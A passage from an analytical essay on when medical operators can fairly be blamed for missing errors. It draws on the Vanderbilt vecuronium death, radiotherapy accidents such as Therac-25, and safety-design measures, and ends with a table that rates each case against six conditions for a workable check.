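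The name on the vial met almost every condition for a workable check. It did not depend on the cabinet's search, it distinguished the two drugs, and Vaught could read it in a moment without special training. She could also have declined to inject the drug. The one condition in doubt is whether she could give the check her attention, because she was training a new nurse and had been on her way to another job. According to NewsChannel 5's *TBI report on nurse killing patient*, she told state investigators that she should not have let anything distract her from the medication.

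The technician had a much poorer check, because a paralysed patient looked the same on that camera as a sedated one. ISMP recommends monitoring sedated patients with pulse oximetry, which measures oxygen in the blood. This would have given staff a way to tell the two apart. Someone standing beside Murphey could also have seen that she had stopped breathing, perhaps in time to ventilate her.

Prosecutors blamed Vaught for missing many chances to catch the error. WVLT's *Prosecutors* (2022) reports their claim that she overlooked at least ten warnings and must have looked directly at the one on the cap while drawing up the drug. University of Florida's *Vanderbilt Case* (2022) lists checks she skipped, including confirming the drug at the cabinet and at the bedside, and staying to watch the patient's reaction.

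If each of the ten warnings had an independent 50 percent chance of catching her attention, she would have missed all ten only about once in 1,000 times (0.5¹⁰). Missing all of them suggests a common cause, but the number of warnings doesn't show whether she was careless throughout or so sure the drug was Versed that she interpreted everything she read to fit that belief.

The case against blaming Vaught alone is that the hospital shared responsibility. She had told the nursing board that overrides were part of daily practice, and that a nurse could not get even a bag of fluids without one. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that a former Vanderbilt nurse, a prosecution witness, confirmed that the cabinets were causing delays and that nurses could use overrides to avoid them. A state investigator testified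 that the health department thought the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the state punished only Vaught. The hospital had not reported the error to regulators, although the law required it to, and had told the medical examiner's office that Murphey died of natural causes.

ECRI's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* criticises the defence for not fully explaining these failures to the jury, including how a two-letter search could lead to a paralysing drug. In March 2022 the jury convicted Vaught of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, but acquitted her of reckless homicide. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The state had already revoked her nursing licence.

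Leveson's rule does not excuse Vaught, because she had a way to detect the error and did not use it. It was fair to hold her partly responsible. Whether a criminal court was the right place to do so is a separate question. The jury did not find that she had been reckless, which would have meant consciously ignoring a serious risk. Under a just culture policy, her use of the override would normally have led to coaching, since her colleagues apparently used it too.

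### When operators catch errors without help

Operators often catch faults that nobody equipped them to find. The physicist at Tyler, for example, tracked down the Therac-25's fault with instruments that gave him a means of detection the manufacturer had not supplied. The rule should therefore require that such a means exists, whoever provides it. A hospital that assigns verification should find out whether one exists.

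Catching an error does not show that a check is reliable, either. In 2005 a junior planner at a Scottish clinic made a mistake that gave a young patient 67 percent too much radiation to the head at each session. A more senior planner checked the calculation and missed the mistake. By the time the patient had received 19 sessions, the junior planner had made the same mistake in another plan. This time the checker noticed, and staff then found the original error. The patient died nine months after the accident.

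ICRP adds that the clinic had fewer planning staff than the professional body recommended. Without records of all errors, including those that staff caught before any harm, nobody can say how often such a check works, and errors that nobody notices leave no record.

### How good a check has to be

No check catches every error, so if responsibility required a perfect check, no operator could be held responsible. Whether a check is good enough for safety depends on the harm caused by the errors it misses. In the illustration above, the independent measurement still missed two wrong doses a year. A hospital might tolerate that if each were a 5 percent error in a single session, but if each were a fatal overdose, it would need an interlock.

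Blame needs a different standard. A check that catches half of all errors may be worth making, but a single miss then says little about the person who made it. Suppose that 1 operator in 10 is careless and misses every error, while the others are careful. The share of misses that come from careless operators depends on how often careful ones miss the same error:

| Careful operators miss the error | Chance that an operator who missed it is careless |
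|---|---|
| 50 percent of the time | 18 percent |
| 10 percent of the time | 53 percent |
| 2 percent of the time | 85 percent |

In the first row, the chance is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18 percent. The proportion of careless operators here is invented, and investigators usually have other evidence about an operator's conduct. But they still need some idea of how often careful people make a miss in order to interpret it. A simulation with competent staff, like the test of the Edmonton pump, can provide a rough estimate.

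### More information, more grounds for blame

As with the warning labels about key bounce, giving operators more information can make it easier to blame them. The screen in New York and the cap at Vanderbilt became evidence against the people who missed them. ISMP acknowledges that the warnings on caps "have not been consistently effective". In 2018 the FDA asked manufacturers to print the paralysis warning in bold red type on the front of the label too. This may save patients, but a nurse who overlooks the new label will look more careless than Vaught did.

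Operators should be given information even if it exposes them to blame, because withholding it would harm patients. But a display should count as a means of detection only after a test has shown that people notice it in ordinary working conditions. For the New York console, testers would show radiotherapists an open collimator among many normal treatments and count how many stopped the beam.

Investigators also need to know whether the display was working. Leveson reviewed newer safety-critical systems and found that some let operators turn off alarms without leaving any sign that the alarms were off, so the next operator could seem to have ignored an alarm that never sounded.

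### Whether safe design makes the human check unnecessary

If relying on operators is unrealistic, as Leveson argues, it may be better to design out the error or let a machine do the checking. The Vanderbilt accident supports this view. ISMP recommends that cabinets require about five letters of a drug's name. Three would have been enough at Vanderbilt, since "VER" does not match vecuronium. And if the cabinet had searched brand and generic names together, Vaught would probably have found the Versed and had no reason to use the override.

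Hospitals can also keep paralysing drugs in sealed boxes and scan a drug's barcode before giving it. A scan compares the vial with the order, so it does not depend on what the nurse believes she is holding.

Such measures have limits. Emergency staff may need a paralysing drug immediately to put a patient on a ventilator, so a hospital cannot block every override. ISMP notes that a cabinet can prompt staff to say whether the patient is on a ventilator but may be unable to withhold the drug if they answer no.

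Automatic checks can fail as well. ICRP describes a radiotherapy machine with an interlock that should have prevented treatment if the radiation output drifted too far. The technician who installed it had apparently widened the permitted range to more than 10 percent either way and forgotten to reset it. Three patients received 12 percent too little radiation one afternoon. The staff discovered the drift the next morning, during their daily measurement of the beam.

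Automation left somebody to check the interlock, as Bainbridge would have expected. But a daily measurement is a much more reasonable job than watching a screen for a rare fault, because the staff do it at a fixed time with their own instrument and know what the reading should be.

Most hospitals cannot check an entire machine. Leveson and Turner quote J.A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute, who said that many physicists test the interlocks on a new machine but few have the time or resources to assess its whole safety design. He suggested that an independent panel analyse each new type of accelerator before hospitals use it.

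Even with better-designed machines, hospitals need operators to check what the machines cannot, such as whether the doctor ordered the right drug for the patient.

### The cases against the six conditions

Lack of authority to stop was seldom the problem in these cases. The cases differ most clearly in whether the operator had a signal and whether that signal was independent. Operators in Panama and at Vanderbilt had an independent signal and did not use it, while the Tyler operator had no signal. A dash in the table means that the condition could not have made a difference because the operator had nothing to notice. Some entries are judgements from incomplete evidence.

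| Operator and error | Independent information | Signal that discriminates | Time | Attention | Knowledge | Authority to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler, first beam | No | No | No | – | No | Yes |
| Therac-25, Yakima, 1987 | Yes, the turntable | Yes | Yes | Not directed to it | No | Yes |
| Panama, physicists | Yes, a manual calculation | Yes | Yes, though busy | No routine check | Yes | Probably |
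| Edmonton, second nurse | Partly; saw 28.8 first | Weak; the label also showed 28.8 | Short | Divided | Partly | Probably |
| Key bounce, nurses | Yes, the prescription | Yes, an extra digit | Yes | Easily lost in noise | After the 2006 warning | Yes |
| Bridgend, lost readings | No | No | – | – | No | – |
| TruDi, if the claims are true | Limited | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Mammogram experiment, radiologists | Yes, the image | Partly | Unclear | Influenced by the suggestion | Varied with experience | Yes |
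| New York, physicist | Yes, a phantom test | Yes | Unclear | Test left out | Yes | Probably |
| New York, radiotherapists | Yes, an accurate screen | Only if they knew the plan | Yes, to limit the dose | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Vanderbilt, nurse | Yes, the name on the vial | Yes | Yes | Distracted | Yes | Yes |
| Vanderbilt, technician | Yes, a camera | No | Yes | Intermittent | No | Unclear |
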